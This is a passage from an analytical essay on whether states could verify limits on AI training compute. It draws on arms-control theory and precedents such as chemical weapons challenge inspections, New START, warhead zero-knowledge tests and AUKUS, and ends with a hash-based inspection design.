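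Arnold's first objection is that MAIM relies on monitoring the wrong things. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasises computing power, chips and data centers, but progress may come from new algorithms, new model designs or ways of learning from less data. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek had published the computing costs of R1's base model the month before, and officials had overlooked them. Still, a military laboratory with an equally good idea would not publish it. *Superintelligence Strategy* does propose monitoring what a rival's scientists are doing, not only its hardware, and that might reveal such an idea if spies can get close enough to the work.

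He also argues that progress could be too fast to observe. If a state fears that its rival is days from a breakthrough, it may attack on poor evidence, and the rival, expecting this, may attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a slower recursion and would let states set their red lines earlier. That reduces the risk of missing a breakthrough but causes more false alarms.

The third objection is that there are many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, several with more than one site. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help in the "far future", when development needs less computing power and centralization. Arnold replies that such tools don't exist and may arrive too late.

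A better defense of MAIM is that the largest training runs are still physically conspicuous. A state that wants to dominate the others must get ahead of the commercial frontier, where a training run takes 120 to 580 megawatts by the estimates above. Only a limited number of sites can supply that much power. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. This argument is persuasive when a state seeks dominance from a secret site. It is less persuasive for a fixed limit such as 10^26 FLOP, because better methods will let ever smaller sites reach it. It also doesn't help when outsiders can see a large government data center but can't tell what it is used for.

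Arnold's last objection is that spying itself can cause escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the "relative ease of (cyber) espionage", but access that reveals a rival's progress may also let the spy copy the work and catch up. States will respond with tighter secrecy and perhaps with false information about their progress, which makes the remaining evidence less reliable. Arnold notes that the Cold War powers tolerated some of each other's spying, though botched missions nearly led to dangerous escalation. Such tolerance would be harder to sustain under MAIM, because a government that finds an intruder in its classified network cannot tell whether they came to check compliance with a limit, steal a model or prepare to sabotage it.

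## Why can checking military computing endanger the state that is checked?

Outside evidence seldom reveals what the chips in a known building are doing, so a rival that wants to check a limit on training will eventually ask to inspect the site. The host has reason to refuse even if it is complying, because an inspector who learns enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also learn how to disable the cluster. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind.

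### Coe and Vaynman's model

The model has two states, a host that could arm itself and an inspecting state that wants to prevent this. In each round, the inspecting state either offers the host a share of whatever they are disputing, such as territory, or takes a costly step against it. That step could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The host chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to pay for an attempt at arming, which may fail.

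Admitting inspectors makes it more likely that the inspecting state will notice an attempt to cheat. It may also improve that state's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors see more than the weapon they came to look for. Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The host would admit enough inspectors to make cheating pointless, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

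With the side effect, a deal has to meet two requirements. The chance of detection, τ, must be high enough to deter the host from cheating. The access that produces it must also be limited enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned:

lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ τ ≤ highest τ that is safe for the host

If deterring cheating requires more transparency than a state can safely allow, no inspection will satisfy both sides. The states can avoid this trade-off if satellites and spies already detect enough to deter cheating, because they then don't need inspectors.

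The following numbers are invented. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to each state, compared with having no deal. A secret attempt to arm costs the host 2 and succeeds one time in five, and success is worth 40. If the attempt fails and nobody notices, the host keeps the benefits of the deal. Ignoring any preference for earlier gains, cheating is worth

0.2 × 40 − 2 + 0.8 × (1 − τ) × 10

This equals 10 when τ is 50 percent, so the host will comply if the chance of detection is higher than that. The inspecting state will comply as long as it could gain less than 10 by exploiting what it has seen.

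| Access | Chance of detection | Value of cheating to the host | Value of exploiting the access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 11.6 | 0 | The host cheats |
| Chip counts and power meters | 60% | 9.2 | 4 | The deal holds |
| Job records and network plans | 90% | 6.8 | 15 | The inspecting state attacks |

If the cluster also ran the host's intelligence analysis, so that even the chip counts and power meter readings were worth 12 to an attacker, none of the three kinds of access would support a deal.

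The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. Inspections of data centers are likely to produce many false alarms, so the model is probably too optimistic here.

This danger also gives states an innocent reason for secrecy. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that a state with no deal stays closed even though everyone expects it to arm. It does so to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its intentions. A government that refuses to let foreigners into a classified data center may therefore have no forbidden training run there.

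### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries, which together account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The most disputed sites were his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. Inspectors could not investigate how the programmes were hidden without also learning how he was protected. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

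Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check compliance. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscripts could quickly rejoin the army. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want anyone to see the "bareness of the cupboard".

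During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in the 1970s, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. Checking mobile medium-range missiles required inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles provided for narrower inspections.

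Coe and Vaynman chose their three cases themselves, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off prevents agreements. Others blame domestic politics for many of the same failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy only because the trade-off rules out the intrusive inspections they demand. This may be right, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate. Iraq is still a useful warning for classified computing, because the host feared what weapons inspectors would learn about something else in the same building.

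### Where shared data centers fit

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI the work of Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies on two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. If it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is high, a close look exposes more unrelated secrets.

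Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Long-range missiles in the 1970s were among the easiest to limit because they were easy to distinguish from space rockets and had few uses. Plants that make nuclear fuel can also make material for bombs, but states accept inspectors there because the plants are isolated from the rest of the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft. Ships have many uses, but warships look different from merchant ships, so rivals could watch them from outside. Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites are widely used, and their military versions are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and found almost no agreements in it. The exception, the treaty on biological weapons, has no standing inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI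 to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of what they possess.

Training and inference look alike from outside a shared data center, and one building may serve several agencies as well as private companies. An inspector who goes inside to look for one training run could also see other users' secrets.

However, a limit on the size of training runs is narrower than a limit on military AI in general. Daley places large clusters between the easy and the hard cases because they are industrial installations that need scarce chips and a lot of power. Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, claiming that a project to build superintelligence would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications" and not integrated with the economy. This is plausible for a dedicated site, but much less so for a 10^26 FLOP training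 run in a cloud that intelligence agencies use every day.

A technology can also become easier to check. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. Once it put its missiles in silos, American analysts could easily tell missiles from spacecraft. A government could similarly make its computing easier to check by keeping large training clusters in separate buildings from its analysts' machines. This would cost money and reduce flexibility, and the analysts' building would still contain chips that could train a model.

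### What an inspector could learn

An inspector who counts the chips in a classified cluster and notes their type can work out the host's breakout time and how much computing it could use in a war, for instance to sort satellite images or plan drone strikes. Usage records would show how much capacity is spare, and breakdown records would show which parts of the power or cooling system are unreliable. According to Daley, a monitor might also learn a state's bottlenecks and how quickly it can mobilise its computing.

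Activity records could also reveal which halls do intelligence work. If one hall becomes busy the night before every military operation, a rival that notices the pattern will have warning of future operations. The length and timing of large jobs would reveal something about training methods, which a competitor could copy. Daley warns that even a series of reports that each training run was below the threshold might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

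China has published less about its military computing, so it has more to lose from being checked. Even a list of site addresses could be a serious disclosure for Beijing. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for closed states, especially where the military runs the sites.

All of this could help a saboteur, and under MAIM states enforce restraint through sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to open their data centers to one another, so an inspecting state would visit buildings it had openly threatened to disable. A floor plan, a list of network equipment or the location of the cooling pumps would improve the sabotage plans that the state presumably maintains.

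A defender of MAIM could say that this vulnerability is intentional, since a state that cannot protect its cluster has less reason to attempt a breakout. The vulnerability might be acceptable for a cluster that only trains models, but a classified cluster may also run software that commanders depend on. A rival would then have reason to disable it in a war over Taiwan, even if the host had never exceeded the limit. The host therefore has to consider every conflict in which a rival could use the information, not only disputes about AI.

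### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better instruments sometimes make the problem worse. Better satellites help, because they work from outside and an agreement gives them no new access. For equipment inside a site, much depends on what she calls demonstrable control, the ability to show the host exactly what the equipment collects. A host can fix a camera's direction and resolution in advance. It has less control over a human inspector, because it can decide where the inspector goes and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around or remembering.

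Vaynman rates AI poorly on this test. A state that uses AI to analyse inspection data will be reluctant to show how the software works, because its armed forces may use similar software elsewhere. The host then has to guess what the inspecting state could deduce by combining a few power readings with satellite images and stolen messages. Vaynman suggests that rivals could develop a monitoring tool together, so that both understand its limits. She also thinks inspectors may keep relying on cameras and their own eyes, because everyone knows how much these can reveal.

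Daley describes how this concern could create a feedback loop. His example is a deal between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size, which would give warning without capping training. The host fears what a rival could infer from its data, now or years later with better software, so it provides less. The inspecting state becomes less certain and asks for more access. Opponents of the deal at home cite the remaining uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments.

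The invented figures above show how better software could ruin a working deal. Suppose it raises the chance that chip counts and power meters reveal cheating from 60 to 70 percent, but also raises the value of those readings to an attacker from 4 to 11. The inspecting state now gains more by attacking than by keeping the deal. If the host responds by withholding half the readings, and the chance of detection falls to 45 percent, cheating becomes worthwhile for the host.

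Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring should separate the answer to the agreed question, such as whether a run stayed below the threshold, from everything else the equipment could pick up. The host should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He wants experts from both sides to test how much each method reveals, including when queries are repeated and when the results are combined with other data. He would have the parties agree beforehand which kinds of cheating the tests must cover, to prevent opponents from inventing new doubts whenever a deal is close.

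Daley admits that some leakage is unavoidable, that his measures would slow the loop without breaking it, and that nobody knows whether filterability can work against a determined state. He offers an argument but does not measure how strong the loop is. The 1987 missile treaty is a partial counterexample, since it shows that reciprocal inspections can also reduce demands. When the United States considered what its own inspection demands would expose at home, it asked for less access, and the two sides reached a deal.

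### Does secrecy make verification impossible?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, are among the most categorical pessimists about verification. They write that "meaningful verification regimes are almost impossible against an adversary regime". Their footnote says that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim and that they edited it. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. They argue that American law would force American companies to comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that China's side did not. They also argue that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down because it lags in chips and leading models. They want the United States to deny China chips and move as fast as possible.

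Expecting states to cheat doesn't show that verification would fail. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that the host will cheat whenever it benefits from doing so, and they examine whether inspectors can remove that benefit. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but they also say that the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, which was a failure of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain and France thought the intrusive inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted.

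Dodge and Hochberg also observe that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. This is a good argument against limits on use, but it has little bearing on limits on training compute. They add that chip-hours are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet their policy depends on controlling where the chips go. If a government can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it can probably count many of them for an agreement. The smuggling they describe weakens both export controls and chip counts.

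They argue more convincingly that, because the two political systems differ, a secret training run would be more likely to become public in the United States than in China. Equal inspection rights would not remove that difference, so Washington would need a higher chance of detection in China than Beijing would need in the United States.

A more careful case for impossibility combines the two theories. Classified clusters are hard to distinguish and full of other secrets, so the access needed to deter cheating may exceed what any host could safely allow. This could well be true if an inspector wants to read the job records of a working intelligence cloud. But the method of inspection can change both limits in the model. For the 1987 treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted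 ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether the host is complying, though the penetration of the teams in Iraq shows why a host might not trust one. Detection also does not have to be perfect, since anything above 50 percent was enough in the illustration.

The limits also depend on how much each side fears an unchecked race. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as those who want to race believe. They argue that a race would risk preventive attack and loss of control, dangers that also underlie MAIM, and they add that the winner would concentrate power dangerously at home. Each state would then prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, which verification can resolve.

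In the illustration, suppose this fear raises the value of the deal from 10 to 16 for each side. A 22 percent chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating, and satellites and spies could provide that. Even full access to job records would no longer tempt the inspecting state to attack. But if superintelligence is decisive, successful cheating is worth more too. If its value rises from 40 to 60, the required chance of detection goes back up to 53 percent. Daley adds that a state with a large lead may see no reason to warn rivals if it believes the lead will be decisive. Fear of the race therefore helps verification only if the leading state doubts that it can win safely.

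States have inspected secret military programmes before, so secrecy does not always defeat verification. It may do so for some classified clusters, but testing that would require figures for how much cheating a given set of readings would catch and how much else a rival could infer from them. Daley knows of a method for measuring such leakage. Researchers have demonstrated it on six narrow tasks, none of which involved a full inspection system facing a hostile state.

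## How did earlier agreements inspect secret military sites?

Earlier agreements got inspectors into secret military sites by restricting what they could see, measure and ask. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for such inspections, but no state has yet used them to inspect a suspected violator. Rivals did inspect each other year after year, but to check much simpler facts, such as how many warheads a particular missile carried.

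### Managed access at a suspected weapons site

Any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the team, and the accused state has no veto. Blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), which is 31 of its 41 members.

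The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets a timetable for inspections. At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, the host learns which site they want to inspect. It may dispute the boundary they have drawn around the site and propose a wider one, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. To prevent evidence from being driven away, the host must begin logging departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and the inspectors take over the monitoring once they reach the perimeter. They may check departing trucks, but not people or private cars.

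Inside the site, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see in each place, a process called managed access. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether certain listed substances are present. It may also have the inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random rather than open them all. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may withhold things for national security, but not to conceal a violation.

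Suppose the inspectors come to a locked hall at an air base, and the host says it contains a secret radar. The host could cover the radar, open the door and let them test the air for nerve agents. The inspectors would see that the hall has no chemical reactors, tanks or heavy ventilation, and they would learn very little about the radar. The method works because making chemical weapons requires bulky equipment and leaves traces, and inspectors can look for both without examining the radar.

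Inspectors cannot force their way in, but their report must state how much access the host gave them, so any refusal is recorded. The team includes no citizens of the accusing or accused state. The accusing state may send an observer, and the host decides how far inside the observer may go.

As of July 2025, no OPCW member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997, according to the organisation's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW keeps inspectors trained for one, but 51 members had not designated an airport or other point of entry for them. States prefer gentler steps, such as formal requests for clarification. Five European governments sent Russia one in March 2026, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

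States have good reasons not to request a challenge inspection. An accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy, and if the inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and invited a challenge in return. Many problems also never lead to a challenge. Trapp reports that informal clarification and technical help dealt well with a range of lapses until the use of chemical weapons in Syria divided the organisation. The possibility of a challenge may also deter cheating, but nobody can demonstrate this from a procedure no state has used.

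Routine inspections have a far better record, and the OPCW has carried out thousands of them at sites that states declared. Declared sites also open faster in a challenge inspection. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and for most kinds of declared site the briefing before entry can last no more than three hours. A government that declared its classified data centers could agree on what to cover long before inspectors arrived, whereas at an undeclared one that negotiation would start only once they reached the site.

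### Counting covered warheads

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, relied on routine inspections. It took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, with a unique identifier for each missile and bomber. Between lists, they notified each other when a weapon changed bases or entered or left service, sending more than 25,000 notifications in all.

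Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host's crew opened its nose to show the warheads under covers. The inspectors counted the covered objects, without needing to see the warheads themselves, and compared the total with the number the host had declared.

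Random choice let a few visits test a long list. If the host had lied about one missile in ten, a single visit would have had a 10 percent chance of exposing it, but ten visits would have had a chance of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Vladimir Putin complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. He may have been looking for a pretext, but his complaint illustrates the transparency-security trade-off. The United States then withheld its own data, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

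The Open Skies Treaty, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer as a model for AI, dealt with the same fear by letting the host control the instrument. Its flights could cover a member's entire territory at 72 hours' notice. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Specialists from the other members examined each aircraft and its sensors beforehand, the host's officers flew along, and any member could buy copies of the pictures, so everyone knew what the flights could reveal. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The treaty is a good model for agreeing on a sensor, but its cameras would have shown little about a data center beyond the roof and the cooling equipment.

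### Proving that a warhead is real

An inspector who counts covered objects cannot tell whether they are real warheads. This matters little for a limit on deployed weapons, because a state that passed off dummies as warheads would only use up its own allowance. But if states agree to destroy warheads, one could cheat by handing over dummies and keeping the real ones. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* notes that past treaties had no reliable way to verify that warheads were dismantled, so they concentrated on missiles and bombers instead.

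Radiation measurements could identify a real warhead, but they would also reveal its design. The older solution is an information barrier, a sealed computer that analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such equipment under the Trilateral Initiative. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) notes that the equipment confirmed only that an object contained at least a minimum mass of plutonium and that the mix of isotopes was within limits. The three parties never put the equipment into routine use.

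The host needs to be sure that the sealed computer doesn't store or leak the measurement, and the inspector needs to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show a green light. The computer will most likely stay with the host between visits, which gives the host time to tamper with it. Glaser and colleagues add that a host who knows the test criteria also knows which frauds will pass. If the minimum mass were two kilograms, a host could remove any material above that from each warhead and still get a green light.

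In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do without the secret measurement. They used the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

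For warheads, the marbles are neutrons. The later laboratory version works as follows:

1. In private, the host prepares several sets of detectors, each already loaded with the "negative" of a neutron image of a genuine warhead.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to use on a trusted reference warhead and which on the warhead under test.
3. A neutron beam passes through each warhead and adds its image to the negative.
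4. Both sides count the total in every detector.

If the detector at some position would register N_ref neutrons behind the reference warhead, the host preloads it with N_max − N_ref, where N_max is a total agreed in advance. After the test the detector shows

(N_max − N_ref) + N_item

which equals N_max if the item under test matches the reference. With an N_max of 1,000 and a reference count of 300, the host would preload 700. A genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000 there and at every other position, apart from random noise, so the inspector sees a flat image that contains no design information. A fake that let 400 neutrons through would bring it to 1,100.

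A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors with the negative of the fake instead, so the inspector chooses which set goes behind which item. With one reference and one test item, the doctored set has an even chance of ending up behind the fake. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood. They used seven detectors filled with droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the measurement needed no electronics that either side could hack. A matching arrangement of cubes gave a flat result around the expected total of 1,191 bubbles. The detectors exposed three of four fakes: a mirror image, one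 with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a discrepancy that large about 1.3 percent of the time, so Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

They also calculated the chance that a host could cheat undetected with nine fakes and one real reference warhead. The inspector would have a 10 percent chance of giving the one honest set of detectors to the reference, in which case everything would match. If the test also missed a tenth of all mismatches, the host would escape detection 19 percent of the time in a single round. The remaining 81 percent chance of being caught might be enough to deter a government that had a lot to lose.

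The experiment used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, raised more basic problems. The procedure shows only that objects are alike, so a set of identical empty containers would also pass. Someone therefore has to confirm that the reference warhead is real, perhaps by taking it from a deployed missile, and guard it between inspections. A failed test can also reveal secrets, because the counts no longer cancel out. If the neutron source failed to switch on, for example, the inspector would see the entire negative. Cryptographers can easily repeat a digital test thousands of times, whereas one warhead measurement could take hours.

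*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes the ideal protocol for verifying warheads as not entirely formulated, even after decades of research. Verifying a training run is easier in one respect because its records are already digital, so cryptographic proofs can work on them directly.

### The exemption for naval reactors

The closest precedent for a military exemption comes from nuclear safeguards, the IAEA inspections to verify that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to bombs. These states may still use nuclear material for military purposes other than explosives, chiefly to power submarines. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) lets them withdraw the material from inspection for as long as that use lasts.

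The state has to tell the IAEA what it is doing and declare that it won't use the material for weapons. The two then agree on when safeguards stop and resume, and the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it. If the material were submarine fuel, the IAEA would know how much uranium was outside inspection but not how the submarine used it.

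The exclusion protects the design of naval reactors and their fuel, how far a submarine can travel between refuellings, and details of its deployments, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2021). InDepthNews reports that the states that had earlier kept such military work out of the safeguards system also played a key role in adding paragraph 14 during the negotiations of 1970 to 1972. They left it in general terms, and no state used it for half a century.

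That changed in September 2021 with AUKUS, a pact under which the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia would be the first state to use the provision. Arms Control Association's *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal* quotes Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, as saying that the necessary arrangement "has never been done before". A paper critical of the pact, which the IAEA circulated in 2023, estimates that the reactors will need two tonnes or more of weapons-grade uranium. That is enough for more than 70 bombs by the agency's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb.

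Critics worry less about Australia than about the precedent, because a state that wanted a bomb could announce a submarine programme and withdraw its uranium from inspection for years. The AUKUS governments reply that their arrangement will be much stricter than paragraph 14 requires. *Charting the Course* (Darwish, 2024) describes the main safeguard, which is that Australia will receive the reactors as complete, welded units whose fuel would be extremely difficult to remove. The UK government's *AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) maintains that the agency will be able to meet its technical objectives at every stage of the submarines' lives. But Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, objects that even the agency's member states have seen almost none of the technical details.

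The welded reactor is the strongest part of the AUKUS case because it limits what Australia could do with uninspected nuclear material. Brazil, which is also building a nuclear submarine and has opened talks with the IAEA, will have a harder time offering the same assurance because it enriches its own uranium. An exemption for classified computing would face the same problem with no equivalent of the welded reactor, since a chip withdrawn from inspection for intelligence analysis can also be used to train a model.

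The precedent also applies less well to the United States and China because, as recognised nuclear powers, they do not have to put their nuclear material under comprehensive safeguards. Paragraph 14 shows how a large group of states accepted an exemption for countries such as Australia, but not how two rivals with large military programmes could accept one for each other.

### Two failures

The 1963 dispute over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections arose because seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have visited the site of a suspicious tremor. If instruments had picked up 100 doubtful tremors a year and one was a bomb, three random visits would have had a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven visits a 7 percent chance. Better instruments that cut the list to ten would have raised the chance with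 three visits to 30 percent, a much larger gain than four extra visits would have brought.

Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Daley notes that the physics was sound, but that nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. The governments gave up on banning underground tests and banned all others, which they could detect from outside. The superpowers then conducted more than a thousand tests underground.

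The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected it, arguing that it would expose defensive research and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Daley also attributes the protocol's failure to disputes over export controls. Inspection was harder for biological weapons because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

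In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, beginning with civilian ones. The civilian visits took place, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories, and Russia kept its own closed. A plan to inspect commercial data centers first and classified ones later could stall at the same point.

### What carries over to computing

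Inspectors could count chips much as they count nuclear material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools and proposes a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data center, modelled on the lists that nuclear plants submit. The agency checks those lists with simple bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

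The same calculation would work for chips with serial numbers, and inspectors could check a random sample of racks, as they did with missiles. Krawec rates the inventory's feasibility as low because no international body exists to collect it, not because counting is difficult. Two governments could set up a joint commission without waiting for a world agency.

The sum doesn't work for models, because copying a file removes nothing from the original stock. At two bytes per weight, the 200-billion-weight model assumed earlier takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. The chemical treaty's rules would have inspectors search the trucks leaving a site, but an engineer could carry the model out in a pocket. New START and the chemical treaty could also require states to destroy weapons and prove it, but deleting a forbidden model in front of inspectors would prove nothing about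 other copies. Daley concludes that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

Computing also leaves much less evidence behind than chemical or nuclear work does. Inspectors have found particles of enriched uranium years after a state moved its equipment. A processor keeps no comparable trace of past calculations, and an operator can wipe the job records in minutes. Under the chemical weapons timetable, a host could have five days between learning which site the inspectors want to visit and letting them in. At the illustrative speeds used earlier, 950,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. Meters or logs that the host cannot secretly alter therefore have to record evidence about training while the chips are running, and inspectors would visit mainly to check those records and the equipment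 that produces them.

The rules for managed access would need rewriting for the same reason. The chemical weapons treaty lets a host country cover its computers and log them off because they are incidental to making nerve gas. In a data center, the computers are what inspectors need to examine. An inspector who saw only covered racks could count them but couldn't tell what the computers had been used for.

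The rules would also have to change faster than arms control rules usually do. Daley mentions scientists who spent two decades developing methods that went into the 1996 nuclear test ban, and he thinks AI needs short cycles of joint testing instead. At the MIT rate given earlier, the computing needed for a particular capability falls by a factor of 27 during three years of talks. Negotiators can work faster when they already have tested methods. The United States and Russia concluded New START in about a year, largely because they had been inspecting each other's missiles since the 1980s, and they let a standing commission adjust technical procedures without reopening the treaty. An AI agreement would need a similar commission with authority over the threshold itself, which is much more than either government has delegated before.

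## Can a state prove what its computers did without revealing the work?

A state could probably prove much about the computing it declares while keeping the content secret. It would have to let the other side record fingerprints of the data entering and leaving its chips, then pick a random sample to be checked in a sealed room. Researchers have built several of the parts, but nobody appears to have assembled the whole system or tested it against a hostile government. On a classified network, the hardest thing to prove is that the record is complete.

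### One inspection, step by step

One of the most detailed public designs is Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Cankaya assumes that the host and the inspecting state are enemies, each with first-rate hackers and the cooperation of its own companies. An inspection would work roughly like this:

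1. Inspectors check that the racks hold the chips the host declared, trace the cables and seal them. Cameras and guards then watch who enters and what they touch.
2. A small device on each cable leaving the cluster copies the traffic and turns each batch into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. The host keeps the data and a list of what each batch was.
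3. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The host feeds the matching data into isolated computers in a sealed room at its own site. They confirm that the data fit the hashes, then repeat the calculation to see whether the declared model really produces that output.
5. The computers decide whether the work was permitted and release only a verdict.

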